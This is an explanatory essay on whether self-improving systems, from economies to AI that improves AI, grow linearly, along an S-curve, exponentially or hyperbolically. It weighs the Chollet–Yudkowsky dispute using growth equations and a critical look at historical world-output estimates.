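# Do self-improving systems grow linearly, along an S-curve or exponentially? The evidence from world output

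## The dispute over Chollet's claim and the terms it uses

A recursively self-improving system produces output that raises its own capacity to produce more. Science is one example, since research produced computers and computers speed up research. An economy that puts part of its output into new machines is another. Economists have long asked whether such systems grow by steady amounts, level off towards a ceiling, or grow faster and faster. The question now also applies to artificial intelligence, because developers increasingly use AI systems to help build the next ones.

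The connection to AI goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design even better ones, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. The paragraph where he argues this, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky quoted in full in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), gives no growth rate or curve.

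François Chollet, who created the deep-learning software library Keras, rejected Good's conclusion in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He wrote that recursively self-improving systems "cannot achieve exponential progress in practice" and that the record shows them tending towards "linear or sigmoidal improvement". Linear progress adds the same amount every year, exponential progress adds the same percentage, and a sigmoid starts nearly exponential and then levels off. Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, answered this claim in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017): "Falsified by a graph of world GDP on almost any timescale." World GDP is the value of everything the world's economy produces in a year. The quotations from Chollet come from Yudkowsky's reply, which reproduces and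 answers his essay passage by passage.

Yudkowsky had brought up GDP earlier in the same reply. Chollet had asked whether recursively improving some quantity X should make X grow exponentially. He said no, arguing that no complex real-world system follows the exponential rule X(t+1) = X(t)·a with a greater than 1, which multiplies X by the same factor in every period. Yudkowsky thought a single glance at world GDP refuted this. His more important point was that if total output keeps growing exponentially, every input it needs must either be keeping up or have a substitute by now. Later he applied the same reasoning to bottlenecks, pointing out that the world economy did not run out of wheat in 1200 and stop.

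One graph can refute only the stronger of Chollet's two wordings. "Cannot" covers every self-improving system, so Yudkowsky's single example refutes it, provided that world output really did grow exponentially. "Tend to" covers only most systems, so it survives one counterexample, even one as large as the world economy. To refute it, Yudkowsky would have needed a sample of systems.

### Observation, cause and forecast

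Chollet makes claims about what shapes growth takes and what causes them, and he predicts that no intelligence explosion will happen. These three claims support one another in his essay, but each can be right or wrong independently of the others.

Chollet's main evidence for the observation is science, which he considered possibly the closest thing to a self-improving AI that anyone can observe. Physics, he wrote, advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950. In *The Singularity is not coming*, Chollet (2012) had already used a simple model to argue that science advances linearly and that a self-improving AI would stagnate. In a later interview on Lex Fridman's AI Podcast (*François Chollet*), he explained why he distrusts the usual evidence for exponential science. Counts of papers and patents track the number of people doing research, so in his view they measure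 the resources science consumes rather than the knowledge it produces. He thinks that knowledge has grown linearly while the resources grew exponentially.

Yudkowsky broadly agreed that recent scientific progress had been linear and objected only to the explanation, so the dispute over the observation is narrower than the word "falsified" suggests. It concerns whether the world economy is an exception, and whether it is the right kind of exception. Chollet could accept that GDP grows exponentially but count it as a measure of resources, like papers and patents. Someone who cares about what an economy can make would count it as a result, and the graph doesn't show which classification is right.

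Chollet named three causes: bottlenecks (inputs that cannot grow as fast as the rest and so hold back the whole), diminishing returns (each further unit of effort yields less than the one before) and counter-reactions from the surroundings. In the interview, he described a device that measures its own acceleration and uses an engine to add more in proportion. On Earth, air resistance would limit its speed. Without air, something else would, perhaps the speed of light. He said research has similar limits. As the number of researchers grows, they spend more time keeping up with each other, newcomers have more to learn before they can contribute, and experiments get more expensive because someone has already run the easy ones.

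Yudkowsky did not deny that such bottlenecks exist. He supposed, for instance, that AI researchers whose brains ran a thousand times faster might advance their field only fifty times faster, because other things would slow them down. This was a guess rather than a measurement, but it illustrates his disagreement with Chollet. He thought a bottleneck could remove most of a gain and still leave a large one. He also stressed that intelligent agents look for ways around an obstacle. A business facing a shortage will try something, whereas the bricks in a heap of uranium, as he had written in 2013, will not try to push out a neutron-absorbing rod.

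The GDP graph is decent evidence on this point, better than it is on the forecast. Chollet wrote "inevitably", but if an economy has kept growing exponentially for a long time, bottlenecks do not inevitably end such growth. Whether people or machines will find a way around the next bottleneck in some other system is a separate question. Yudkowsky's explanation of science's linear progress is also thin. He blamed human bureaucracies for getting in their own way and expected a single unified agent to do better, but he left the evidence for a longer discussion elsewhere.

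That leaves the forecast. Chollet expected AI to join a loop that civilisation has been running for a long time, and to keep it going at a roughly linear pace. Yudkowsky said at the start of the MIRI reply that he would not try to make the whole case for an intelligence explosion and would only examine Chollet's arguments. The graph of world GDP could not have made that case for him anyway. In his 2013 paper he had set out three scenarios for AI that improves AI:

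- In an "intelligence fizzle", returns shrink so fast that reinvestment soon stops paying.
- In an "intelligence combustion", AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy.
- In an "intelligence explosion", a machine improves itself on short timescales and leaves everyone behind.

Yudkowsky listed the roughly exponential growth of the world economy as an argument for combustion. According to this argument, smart people have been making discoveries and reinvesting the proceeds for many decades without growth collapsing or exploding, and replacing human brains with computers should change little. Combustion can still be fast, and he cited the economist Robin Hanson's prediction that the doubling time of world output would fall to between a month and a year. He argued for an explosion on the different ground that humans have never been able to use their inventions to get bigger or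 faster brains, while an AI could. A reader can therefore accept everything he says about GDP and still agree with Chollet that no explosion is coming.

Even if Chollet is right that science has been linear and right about the reasons, some of those reasons may not apply to software, which can be copied, whereas people must each learn a field from scratch. Proof of a ceiling would not settle the forecast either. The philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of the hypothesis, describes it as the claim that artificial agents would quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than their creators. Growth along an S-curve can produce that result if the ceiling is high enough. Toby Ord, who has worked through the mathematics of such explosions, also allows that growth may follow an explosive curve across a huge range of capability and then plateau. In 2017 Yudkowsky compared such limited growth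 to a supernova, whose heat is finite but still too great for a fireproof suit to help.

Some of the disagreement is about what "self-improving" means. Chollet used the term very broadly, applying it to military empires and personal investments as well as science. Yudkowsky complained that this usage covers any process with a positive feedback loop, in which more of something brings about still more of it, and so includes nuclear weapons. The complaint is fair, but it also applies to his own example, the world economy, which is self-improving only in the broad sense. If the term covers only a mind that redesigns itself, it excludes both GDP and science, and there is almost no historical evidence for either side to use. Ord restricts the term to AI but includes cases where humans still do nearly all the work and cases where the gains fizzle out, so his definition at least doesn't assume how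 such systems will grow.

The dispute continues in 2026, with more data. *Lossy self-improvement* again predicts a trend "more linear than exponential", because of friction. Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimated that the loop by which AI improves AI would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describes a report that the AI company Anthropic commissioned from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had gained as much on benchmarks in one year as would previously have taken two, and attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI help with writing code. METR called the estimate substantially uncertain, and Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence for it. Naam's estimate and METR's can both be right, because a feedback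 loop may speed up work that people are driving and still be too weak to continue without them.

### Growth rates, doubling times and GDP

The growth rate of a quantity is its yearly increase as a share of its current level. An economy that goes from 100 to 103 in a year has grown by 3%. If it keeps adding 3 a year, its growth rate falls, to 1.5% by the time it reaches 200. To keep growing at 3%, it has to add more each year than the year before.

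The doubling time is how long a quantity takes to double. For modest growth rates, it is roughly 70 divided by the annual percentage growth, so about 23 years at 3% and 70 years at 1%. When growth is exponential, the doubling time stays the same however large the quantity becomes.

Exponential growth can have a doubling time of any length, although in everyday speech "exponential" means "very fast". Yudkowsky's account of the first artificial nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942, illustrates the difference. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones. Because a small share of the neutrons came out with a delay, the level of the reaction doubled only every two minutes. Fermi shut the pile down after 28 minutes, or fourteen doublings, by which time the level had grown by a factor of about 16,000. If the neutrons that emerge at once had been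 enough to reach 1.0006 without the delayed ones, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second and grown by the same factor in 1.4 seconds. Growth would have been exponential in either case, as it is in an economy that doubles every 23 years.

Graphs of long-run growth usually need a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. Exponential growth appears as a straight line on this scale, and the line's steepness gives the growth rate. The line bends upwards if the rate rises over time and flattens if the rate falls, even though the quantity may still be growing. These differences are hard to see on an ordinary scale, where any long exponential curve looks flat for most of its length and then nearly vertical at the end, as does a curve whose growth rate has been rising all along. An ordinary plot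 of world GDP is therefore enough to rule out linear growth over the long run, but not to show whether growth was exponential.

GDP, or gross domestic product, is the value of all the final goods and services that a country produces in a year. Only final goods are included so that flour isn't counted once at the mill and again in the bread. Adding up all countries gives world GDP, also known as gross world product or world output. If the money value of output rises by 8% while prices rise by 5%, the economy has produced only about 3% more. Real GDP removes the effect of price changes, so it is the figure that matters for growth. The chart that Yudkowsky linked to in 2013 for his remark about exponential growth plots GDP in current US dollars, which are not adjusted for inflation. Inflation compounds too, so such a chart can look exponential even if real output rises in a straight line.

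Total output is also different from output per person. The total is the population multiplied by output per person, so for small changes the two growth rates add. If there are 1% more people and each produces 2% more, total output grows by about 3%. An economy can therefore grow exponentially through population growth alone, without anyone becoming more productive. Yudkowsky appealed to total output. Chollet wrote about problem-solving ability, and output per person is probably a closer measure of that, though a larger population also contains more people who might solve a problem.

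## Linear, exponential, sigmoid and hyperbolic growth defined

Chollet asked whether a quantity must grow exponentially if having more of it makes it easier to get still more. That depends on how much easier. Let x be the level of something that feeds on its own results, such as an economy's output or a stock of knowledge, and suppose that its speed of growth depends only on that level:

dx/dt = s·x^p

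Here dx/dt is the speed, the amount x gains per year at a given moment. The constant s scales the speed, and p, the feedback exponent, determines how strongly the speed depends on the level of x. If p is 0, the level has no effect. Doubling x multiplies the speed by 1.4 if p is 0.5, by 2 if p is 1, and by 2.8 if p is 1.5.

Researchers in several fields use this equation. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) applies it to AI that improves AI, and *Is it growing exponentially fast?* (Chowell and Viboud, 2016) applies it to the early spread of diseases. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) applies it to the world economy and credits a 1960 article on human population by von Foerster, Mora and Amiot.

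Dividing both sides by x^p and adding up the small steps over time gives the level at any date. For a starting level x₀ and any p other than 1, Grosjean and Huillet (2016), in *Deterministic versus stochastic aspects of superexponential population growth models*, state the result as

x(t) = [x₀^(1−p) + s·(1−p)·t]^(1/(1−p))

At p = 1 this formula would divide by zero, and the solution is x₀·e^(st) instead, where e is about 2.718.

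Every row of the table starts at x = 1 and uses s = 0.03. Initial growth is therefore 3% a year in every row except the logistic one, where a ceiling of 10 lowers it to 2.7%.

| Growth | x after 50 years | x after 100 years | x after 200 years | Growth rate in year 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (p = 0) | 2.5 | 4 | 7 | 0.75% |
| p = 0.5 | 3.1 | 6.25 | 16 | 1.2% |
| Exponential (p = 1) | 4.5 | 20.1 | 403 | 3% |
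| Logistic with a ceiling of 10 | 3.3 | 6.9 | 9.8 | 0.9% |
| Hyperbolic (p = 1.5) | 16 | no value after year 67 | – | – |

### Feedback that is too weak for exponential growth

With p = 0, x gains 0.03 every year and reaches 4 after a century. This system has no feedback, because the level of x doesn't affect how fast it grows. A self-improving system can grow linearly only if something cancels the feedback, for instance if improvements get harder to find exactly as fast as the system gets better at finding them. Chollet thinks science works this way, with exponentially growing resources producing linear progress. If he is right, the cancellation needs an explanation, since p is the net result of both effects and the equation gives no reason to expect 0 rather than 0.1 or 0.3.

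With p = 0.5, x follows (1 + 0.015t)² and reaches 6.25 in year 100. The feedback is positive, since x gains more per year as it grows, from 0.03 at the start to 0.075 in year 100. But the growth rate falls from 3% to 1.2%, because the gains grow more slowly than x. The first doubling takes 28 years, the second 39 and the third 55. Chollet was therefore right that positive feedback by itself does not produce exponential growth.

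Epidemics are a good real-world example because each infected person can infect others. Chowell and Viboud collected estimates of p for the first three to five generations of infection in past outbreaks. It was above 0.85 for plague in Bombay in 1905, influenza in San Francisco in 1918 and smallpox in Khulna, Bangladesh, in 1972. For Ebola in the districts of West Africa, it averaged about 0.6, with a range from near 0.1 to near 1. For foot-and-mouth disease on farms in Uruguay, it was about 0.4. The estimates are uncertain because there is little data from so early in an outbreak, but many are well below 1. Possible reasons include people changing their behaviour once a disease spreads, and sick people mostly meeting others who are already infected.

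Growth with p below 1 never reaches a ceiling, however. With p = 0.5, x is 16 in year 200 and 256 in year 1,000. Groth, Koch and Steger (2009), in *When economic growth is less than exponential*, criticise economists for treating everything slower than exponential growth as stagnation, and cite one who concluded that an economy without constant growth "grinds to a halt". They point out that the growth rate can approach zero while output rises without limit. In their terms, the growth rate's percentage decline each year is 1 − p times the growth rate itself. With p = 0.5, an economy growing at 3% a year sees its growth rate shrink by 1.5% a year (from 3% to about 2.96%). Once growth has slowed to 1.2%, the rate shrinks by only 0.6% a year.

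The exponent can also be negative, so that each gain makes the next one slower. With p = −1, x eventually passes any level, but it is only 2.6 after a century and takes about 167,000 years to reach 100. The equation assumes that research effort continues, and Groth and colleagues also found that growth can stop because this effort ends. In one of their models, with a constant population and p below 1, research continues forever only if society gives future generations the same weight as the present one. If it gives the present any more weight, everyone ends up in manufacturing and growth ends.

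Chollet's phrase "linear or sigmoidal" leaves out the range between p = 0 and p = 1. A system in that range improves by a larger amount each year, but its growth never becomes exponential and never levels off.

### Exponential growth as a borderline case

Growth is exponential only when p is exactly 1. In the example, x reaches 20.1 after a century. This is slightly more than the 19.2 that 3% interest compounded annually would give, because each gain immediately starts producing further gains.

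Roodman takes from the 1960 article the observation that exponential growth is the only case in which it doesn't matter whether a system's parts interact. If two populations each grow exponentially at 3%, their total also grows at 3%, whether or not they interact. With any other exponent, interaction changes the total growth. Suppose the system with x = 1 consists of two halves. As one system, it gains 0.030 a year at the start. If the halves are cut off from each other, they gain a total of 0.042 when p is 0.5 and 0.021 when p is 1.5. An exponent below 1 therefore fits a system whose parts hinder each other, as people do when they compete for limited land, while an exponent above 1 fits one whose parts help each other, as when one region copies another's inventions.

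Economists call a result that needs one exact value a knife-edge result. Over short periods, small departures from p = 1 make only a modest difference. After 100 years, x is 13.8 with p = 0.9, 20.1 with p = 1 (exponential growth) and 35.4 with p = 1.1, and errors in historical data can easily hide differences of that size. After 300 years, the values are about 600, 8,100 and 10 billion.

Chowell and Viboud tested how much a small error in p affects forecasts. They simulated outbreaks with p = 0.96, just below the exponential value of 1, then fitted an exponential curve to the first three generations of infection and used it to predict the next three. The predictions quickly diverged from the simulated outbreaks. A good exponential fit to past data is therefore weak evidence about later growth.

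### Hyperbolic growth and its finite date

With p = 1.5, the solution is x = 1/(1 − 0.015t)². It gives 16 at year 50, 100 at year 60 and 10,000 at year 66. At year 66⅔, the bracket reaches zero and the formula gives no finite value.

A quantity growing hyperbolically can become infinite by a fixed date because its doubling times shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. Here the first doubling takes 19.5 years, the second 13.8 and the third 9.8. Each further doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before, so infinitely many take a total of 66.7 years. In an exponential process every doubling takes 23 years, so infinitely many would take forever. The date depends heavily on p. It falls in year 34 with p = 2 and in year 334 with p = 1.1.

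Strictly, only p = 2 produces a hyperbola, but growth with any exponent above 1 is commonly called hyperbolic. Roodman's fit to world output corresponds to a p of about 1.55. Using such a model does not require believing that output will become infinite. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes this, and compares the hyperbola to an exponential that fits the early part of an S-curve. Groth and colleagues accept exponents above 1 only for temporary phases, because lasting growth of this kind would mean infinite output.

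Hyperbolic growth also magnifies small differences in the starting value. *A General Description of Growth Trends* (2022) shows that this happens whenever the growth rate rises with the level. If x starts at 1.01 instead of 1, an exponential process keeps the 1% lead. By year 60, the lead grows to 11% with p = 1.5 and shrinks to about half a percent with p = 0.5. Forecasting a hyperbolic process therefore requires a much more accurate starting value than forecasting an exponential one.

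A rising growth rate does not always lead to infinity at a finite date. That inference depends on the assumption that speed is a power of the level. In Ord's counterexample, speed is proportional to x·log x, so the growth rate rises forever, but slowly enough that x stays finite at every date. He also considers a quantity that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the pattern continues, the quantity grows faster than any exponential but is still finite at every date.

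Improvement also tends to come in rounds. In computer scientist Ray Solomonoff's 1985 model, AI takes over the work of making computers faster. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the faster machines need only one year for the next and six months for the one after, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. This requires rounds that can become arbitrarily short. Ord proves that if every round takes at least some minimum time, x stays finite at every date, however much each round adds. He considers such a minimum very likely for AI, because training a model or building a chip factory takes time. The normal case is then growth that is faster than exponential but does not become infinite at a finite date.

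Researchers use "hyperexponential" in different senses. Grosjean and Huillet use it only for growth that reaches infinity in finite time, while Halley (2026), in *Hyper-exponential growth in an epidemic model*, applies "hyper-exponential" to any growth whose rate is increasing.

### The logistic equation and its ceiling

None of the curves so far levels off at a ceiling while p stays the same. To get a plateau one has to add it, and the simplest way is the logistic equation:

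dx/dt = s·x·(1 − x/K)

K is the ceiling. While x is small compared with K, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. At half the ceiling the bracket is 0.5, which halves the growth rate, and at the ceiling the bracket is zero and growth stops. The equation does not determine K, which has to come either from knowledge of the limit or from fitting the curve to data.

A falling growth rate does not prove that a plateau is coming. In the example, with K = 10, the logistic curve passes 5 in year 73 and reaches 6.9 in year 100, close to the 6.25 of the curve with p = 0.5. The growth rate falls on both curves, and they are never more than 14% apart during the first century. They cross around year 125. By year 200 the logistic curve has reached 9.8 and almost stopped growing, while the other is at 16 and rising by more each year.

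With exact data, the difference would be visible before year 100. Yearly gains on the logistic curve peak at 0.075 when x is half of K and have fallen to 0.064 by year 100. With p = 0.5, the gains are still rising at that point. In real data, ordinary ups and downs can easily hide a difference this small, which is one reason ceilings are hard to see in advance.

Changing the minus sign in the bracket to a plus turns the S-curve into a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, around year 80 with the numbers used here. *A General Description of Growth Trends* uses this change as its simple example of accelerating growth. *Mathematics of Predicting Growth* (2015) puts the two equations into one family, in which the growth rate is a straight-line function of the level. Growth is logistic if the line slopes down and exponential if it is flat. If the line slopes up, x reaches infinity at a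 finite date.

The ceiling and the feedback exponent are separate, and a model can contain both. *Transmission dynamics and control of COVID-19 in Chile, March-October, 2020* multiplies x^p by the logistic bracket, so p controls the early growth and K the final size of the epidemic. With p = 0.5 and K = 10, x would be only 4.4 after a century. With an exponent of 1.5, growth would start out hyperbolic and later level off. We can therefore infer little from evidence of a ceiling about how a system will grow before reaching it.

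K does not have to stay fixed either. *Verhulst-type equation and the universal pattern for global population growth* describes a proposal by Pearl and Reed, about a century old, that human populations follow a chain of logistic curves, each with its own ceiling, and move to the next curve well before reaching the current ceiling, so no plateau would appear in the data. If the ceiling always stayed at ten times the current level, the bracket would always be 0.9 and x would grow exponentially at 2.7%. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* uses a slightly different equation, r·x·(K − x), in which a higher ceiling also speeds up growth. With this equation, growth is hyperbolic if the ceiling stays at twice the current level.

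### How to recognise each shape

The clearest test is to compare the growth rate with the level:

- In linear growth, x gains the same amount every year, and the growth rate halves whenever x doubles.
- With p between 0 and 1, yearly gains increase but the growth rate falls. It falls by the same share at each doubling of x (29% with p = 0.5) and never reaches zero.
- In exponential growth, the growth rate and the doubling time stay constant.
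- In logistic growth, the growth rate falls in proportion to the rise in the level. In the example it drops by 0.3 percentage points for every unit that x gains, and reaches zero at the ceiling.
- In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises with the level, by 41% at each doubling with p = 1.5, and the doubling time shrinks.

Exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic graph, but slower kinds of growth are hard to tell apart. Linear growth, growth with p = 0.5 and logistic growth all bend downwards, so a downward bend does not mean that a ceiling is near.

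For the hyperbolic case with p = 2, *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years* (Nielsen, 2015) recommends plotting 1/x, which falls in a straight line. More generally, x^(1−p) follows a straight line for every p except 1, so with p = 0.5 one would plot the square root of x. Because the reciprocals of large numbers are all close to zero, Nielsen's method squeezes the most recent and most reliable figures into a thin strip at the bottom of the graph. In his graph of world population, the values since the time of Christ are so small compared with the earlier ones that he has to enlarge the lower part to show them.

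He also objects to giving a single doubling time for anything that does not grow exponentially. That seems too strict, because a doubling time can still describe growth at a particular moment. It misleads when someone extends it into the future.

### Why the shape depends on the unit

All of these tests assume that x has a unit. The exponential series in the table grows linearly when measured by its natural logarithm, which is 0 at the start, 1.5 after 50 years and 3 after 100, even though the underlying process is the same. Any smoothly rising curve becomes a straight line on a suitable scale, so "linear progress" is meaningless unless the scale is specified.

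Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings have risen roughly linearly. But the Elo scale is logarithmic, and every 400 points multiply a program's odds of beating a fixed opponent by ten. Measured by those odds, the same programs have improved exponentially. Ord sees no clear answer to which description is better.

Whether growth looks linear can also depend on whether we measure a total or its yearly additions. With p = 0.5, the total grows with the square of time, while the yearly additions rise in a straight line. If an outbreak grew this way, a count of new infections would look linear, but a count of everyone infected so far would not.

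Inputs and results can also follow different growth curves. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, expect the computing power available to AI, adjusted for better algorithms, to keep growing exponentially for some time. They say this may lead AI's abilities to grow linearly, exponentially or somewhere in between. Abilities arrive at a steady pace if each new one takes ten times as much computing power as the last, but they grow exponentially if they increase in proportion to computing power.

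Some features of growth survive a switch to a logarithmic scale. If x becomes infinite at a certain date, so does its logarithm, and a ceiling on x is also a ceiling on its logarithm. Other conversions can create or remove a ceiling. For example, a machine might fail once in 10 tasks, then once in 100 after some improvement, and later once in 1,000. The average number of tasks between failures grows tenfold each time and has no upper limit, while the success rate rises from 90% to 99% to 99.9% and can never pass 100%. Ord uses the same two measures to show that one can become infinite at the moment the other reaches its maximum.

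Real GDP mostly avoids this problem because amounts of money add up. Two identical economies together produce twice as much as one, so "twice as much" has a definite meaning, and statisticians can check whether world output has grown linearly or exponentially. Chollet's comparison of physics before and after 1950 has no unit that adds up this way. "About as much progress" could mean that each half-century produced the same number of important results, which would be linear growth, or that each multiplied what physicists could explain by the same factor, which would be exponential growth.

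## How world output is estimated, and how far the figures can be trusted

Nobody recorded world output for most of history, so researchers reconstruct it by multiplying estimates of the world's population by estimates of the average value of what each person produced in a year. For 10,000 BCE, *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) multiplies 4 million people by $400 per person to get $1.6 billion.

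The $400, in 1990 dollars, is the figure for bare subsistence used by Angus Maddison, an economist who spent much of his career estimating past incomes. People in 10,000 BCE had no money, so the figure represents the value of the food, clothing and shelter that kept a person alive.

The argument for assuming subsistence incomes goes back to the English economist Thomas Malthus. If a better way of farming yields more food, more children survive and the extra people consume the gain, so the population grows while income per person stays about the same. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, relies on this argument to use population as a proxy for output before modern times, and Hanson (2000) considers the resulting estimates reasonable up to about 1500. There is also a limit to how wrong the income figure can be, since people cannot live for long on much less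 than subsistence.

The ancient part of an output series is therefore mostly a population series expressed in dollars. A common estimate for 1 CE is 170 million people, and Maddison put their average income at $467. On these figures, output rose about fiftyfold between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE, while population rose more than fortyfold and average income rose only 17%.

### Where the population figures come from

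Most of the early population figures come, directly or indirectly, from one book, the *Atlas of World Population History* (1978) by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. McEvedy was a psychiatrist who wrote historical atlases for general readers. An influential 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer used the atlas for its figures from 10,000 BCE to 1900, and the economist J. Bradford De Long took his figures from Kremer. Maddison used the atlas to fill gaps after 1500 and relied on it heavily for earlier dates. Roodman uses it too.

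Other population series rarely differ by more than 30% where they overlap, but this agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because their compilers copied and adjusted one another's figures. De Long (1998) remarks in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* that the agreement does not show the estimates are correct. Even Maddison, with two more decades of research to draw on, changed only 23% of the atlas's country figures for the year 1000 and 40% of those for 1500.

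In *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (2021), the Yale economist Timothy Guinnane examines how McEvedy and Jones arrived at their population figures. They had some evidence, such as the censuses of ancient China and Rome, but he considers their figures for most countries before 1500 little more than guesses. For Burma, they cite a count of houses in 1783 and colonial censuses that began in 1871, yet they give population figures back to 400 BCE. They assumed that Afghanistan had half as many people as Iran at every date before 1900. For 35% of countries, they used the same growth figure for the whole period from 1 to 1000 CE.

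Guinnane mainly criticizes research that compares countries. A world total is more reliable than those comparisons because independent errors in the countries' figures partly cancel in the sum. But errors do not cancel if one country's figure is copied from another's, or if the same guess about growth is used for a third of the countries.

A more serious problem here is that McEvedy and Jones had a view about the shape of growth before they settled on their numbers. They defended their world population total for 1 CE partly because it fitted the exponentially rising curve that, they wrote, everyone agreed on, so using that total to test whether population grew exponentially is partly circular. They also inferred population from the kind of economy they thought a region had. Maddison preferred their African figures to older ones because McEvedy and Jones had assumed more dynamic growth, but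 Guinnane points out that neither he nor they had independent evidence about African economies.

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He calls most premodern growth data extremely unreliable. He looked at archaeological datasets, some of which use radiocarbon dates to track population, and still concluded that we are largely ignorant of premodern growth rates. A commenter on his essay pointed out that people who change how they live also change what they leave behind, so more radiocarbon-dated remains need not mean more people.

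There is even less evidence for the period before 10,000 BCE. Kremer and De Long used three population estimates that Edward Deevey published in 1960, including 125,000 people in one million BCE. Hanson called these "forty year old speculations" and replaced them with newer estimates, including one of half a million people between one million and 500,000 BCE. Roodman found that the area and population density given for that estimate multiply to 9.65 million people, not half a million, and the author readily accepted that his paper probably contained an error. Roodman went back to Deevey's figures because nobody had clearly improved on them.

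### Two methods of estimating income

*How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (What We Owe the Future, 2023) found only two attempts to estimate long-run world economic growth with anything close to best-practice methods, Maddison's and De Long's. Maddison estimated incomes for 1, 1000, 1500, 1600, 1700 and 1820 CE, and for a growing number of later dates. De Long wanted to go back a million years, so he needed a way to calculate incomes that nobody had estimated.

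De Long estimated early incomes from population growth, using the Malthusian argument that a higher income makes a population grow faster. In data from the early nineteenth century to about the Second World War, each extra percentage point of yearly population growth went with $1,165 more income per person. He applied this relationship to Kremer's population figures. With no population growth, it gives an income of about $340 per person. Around 1 CE, population in Kremer's series was growing by about 0.055% a year, which adds $64 and makes $404. Around 1000 CE, it was growing by about 0.13% a year, which gives $494.

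Maddison's later figures for the same dates are different. The table shows both sets of incomes multiplied by Kremer's population figures, so only the income estimates differ. De Long's incomes exclude his adjustment for new goods.

| Year (CE) | Population | Income per person, Maddison | Income per person, De Long | Output with Maddison's income | Output with De Long's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
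| 1 | 170 million | $467 | $404 | $79 billion | $69 billion |
| 1000 | 265 million | $453 | $494 | $120 billion | $131 billion |
| 1500 | 425 million | $566 | $512 | $241 billion | $218 billion |

Between the years 1 and 1000, income falls slightly in Maddison's estimates and rises by 22% in De Long's. From 1000 to 1500 it rises in both, but much more in Maddison's. The levels in the table differ by at most about 16%, which is small for figures this old, but the growth rates differ far more. With Maddison's incomes, the growth rate of output more than triples, from 0.04% a year in the first thousand years to 0.14% in the next five hundred. With De Long's, it rises from 0.065% to 0.10%.

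Roodman prefers Maddison's figures to De Long's. He doubts that the relationship between population growth and income while the world was escaping Malthusian conditions can tell us about a period when those conditions held. De Long's method also uses the population figures twice, once to count people and once to infer their income. If the true population in 1 CE was higher than Kremer's estimate, population grew more slowly over the following centuries than Kremer's estimates imply, and De Long's incomes for those centuries are too high.

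Since Maddison's death in 2010, colleagues have continued his work as the Maddison Project. Bolt and van Zanden's *The Maddison Project* (2014) revised his incomes for early modern western Europe but confirmed his levels for Asia. Emanuele Felice, quoted in Equitable Growth's *The Challenges of Updating the Contours of the World Economy*, puts European income in 1500 above $1,000, against Maddison's $771. The higher figure implies more growth in the five centuries before 1500 and less in the three centuries after.

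The current Maddison Project database (2023) covers 169 countries. According to GGDC's *The Maddison Project* (2024), from the Groningen research centre that hosts the project, this edition includes income estimates for 13 countries that reach back centuries before the Industrial Revolution. This is progress, since some of the newer work uses wages and prices from original records, but these estimates don't cover the whole world.

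### How large the errors are

The most widely quoted error ranges come from HYDE, a database of past population and land use that climate researchers rely on. The ranges are ±100% for 10,000 BCE, ±75% for 1 CE, ±25% for 1700, ±5% for 1900 and ±1% for 2000. HYDE does not state how likely the true value is to lie inside them. They also apply only to population, so they leave out any error in the income estimates.

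A literal error of ±100% around 4 million people gives a range of zero to 8 million. Zero is impossible, so it makes more sense to read the error as a factor of two or three in either direction. For 1 CE, an error of ±75% around Kremer's 170 million gives a range of 43 to 298 million. The upper end is higher than his figure for the year 1000, so within the stated error we cannot be sure that the world's population grew during the first millennium.

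Errors of this size can reverse a conclusion about acceleration. In Kremer's figures, population grows by an average of 0.037% a year from 10,000 BCE to 1 CE and by 0.061% a year from then until 1500. If there were really 255 million people in 1 CE, 50% more than his estimate, the first rate becomes 0.042% and the second 0.034%, so growth slows down instead of speeding up. A commenter on Garfinkel's essay made the same point, although he disagreed with much of the rest of the essay.

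Despite their errors, the data are good enough to reject linear growth over the whole twelve thousand years. World output in 2019 was $73.6 trillion in 1990 dollars, about 46,000 times Roodman's figure for 10,000 BCE. If growth had been linear, output would have risen by about $6 billion every year, including the first, when the whole world produced $1.6 billion. Tripling the starting figure would not make this believable. However, the data are much too poor to show on their own whether growth was speeding up in antiquity.

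### Smooth curves that nobody observed

Maddison gives no world income figure between 1 and 1000 CE. Any value for the year 500 has to be interpolated between those two dates, usually along a linear or exponential path. The interpolated values then follow the chosen path, whatever really happened.

In McEvedy and Jones's country figures, Austria gains 250,000 people in every half-century from 1650 to 1800, and Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia each grow by 20% between 1000 and 1100. Guinnane suspects that in many cases McEvedy and Jones chose a round growth figure first and worked out the population from it. They also rounded populations to the nearest 100,000 below a million and the nearest 250,000 above it, which distorts growth rates further. Portugal's population appears to grow by 39% in the fifteenth century, but the unrounded growth could be anywhere from about 20% to about 60%.

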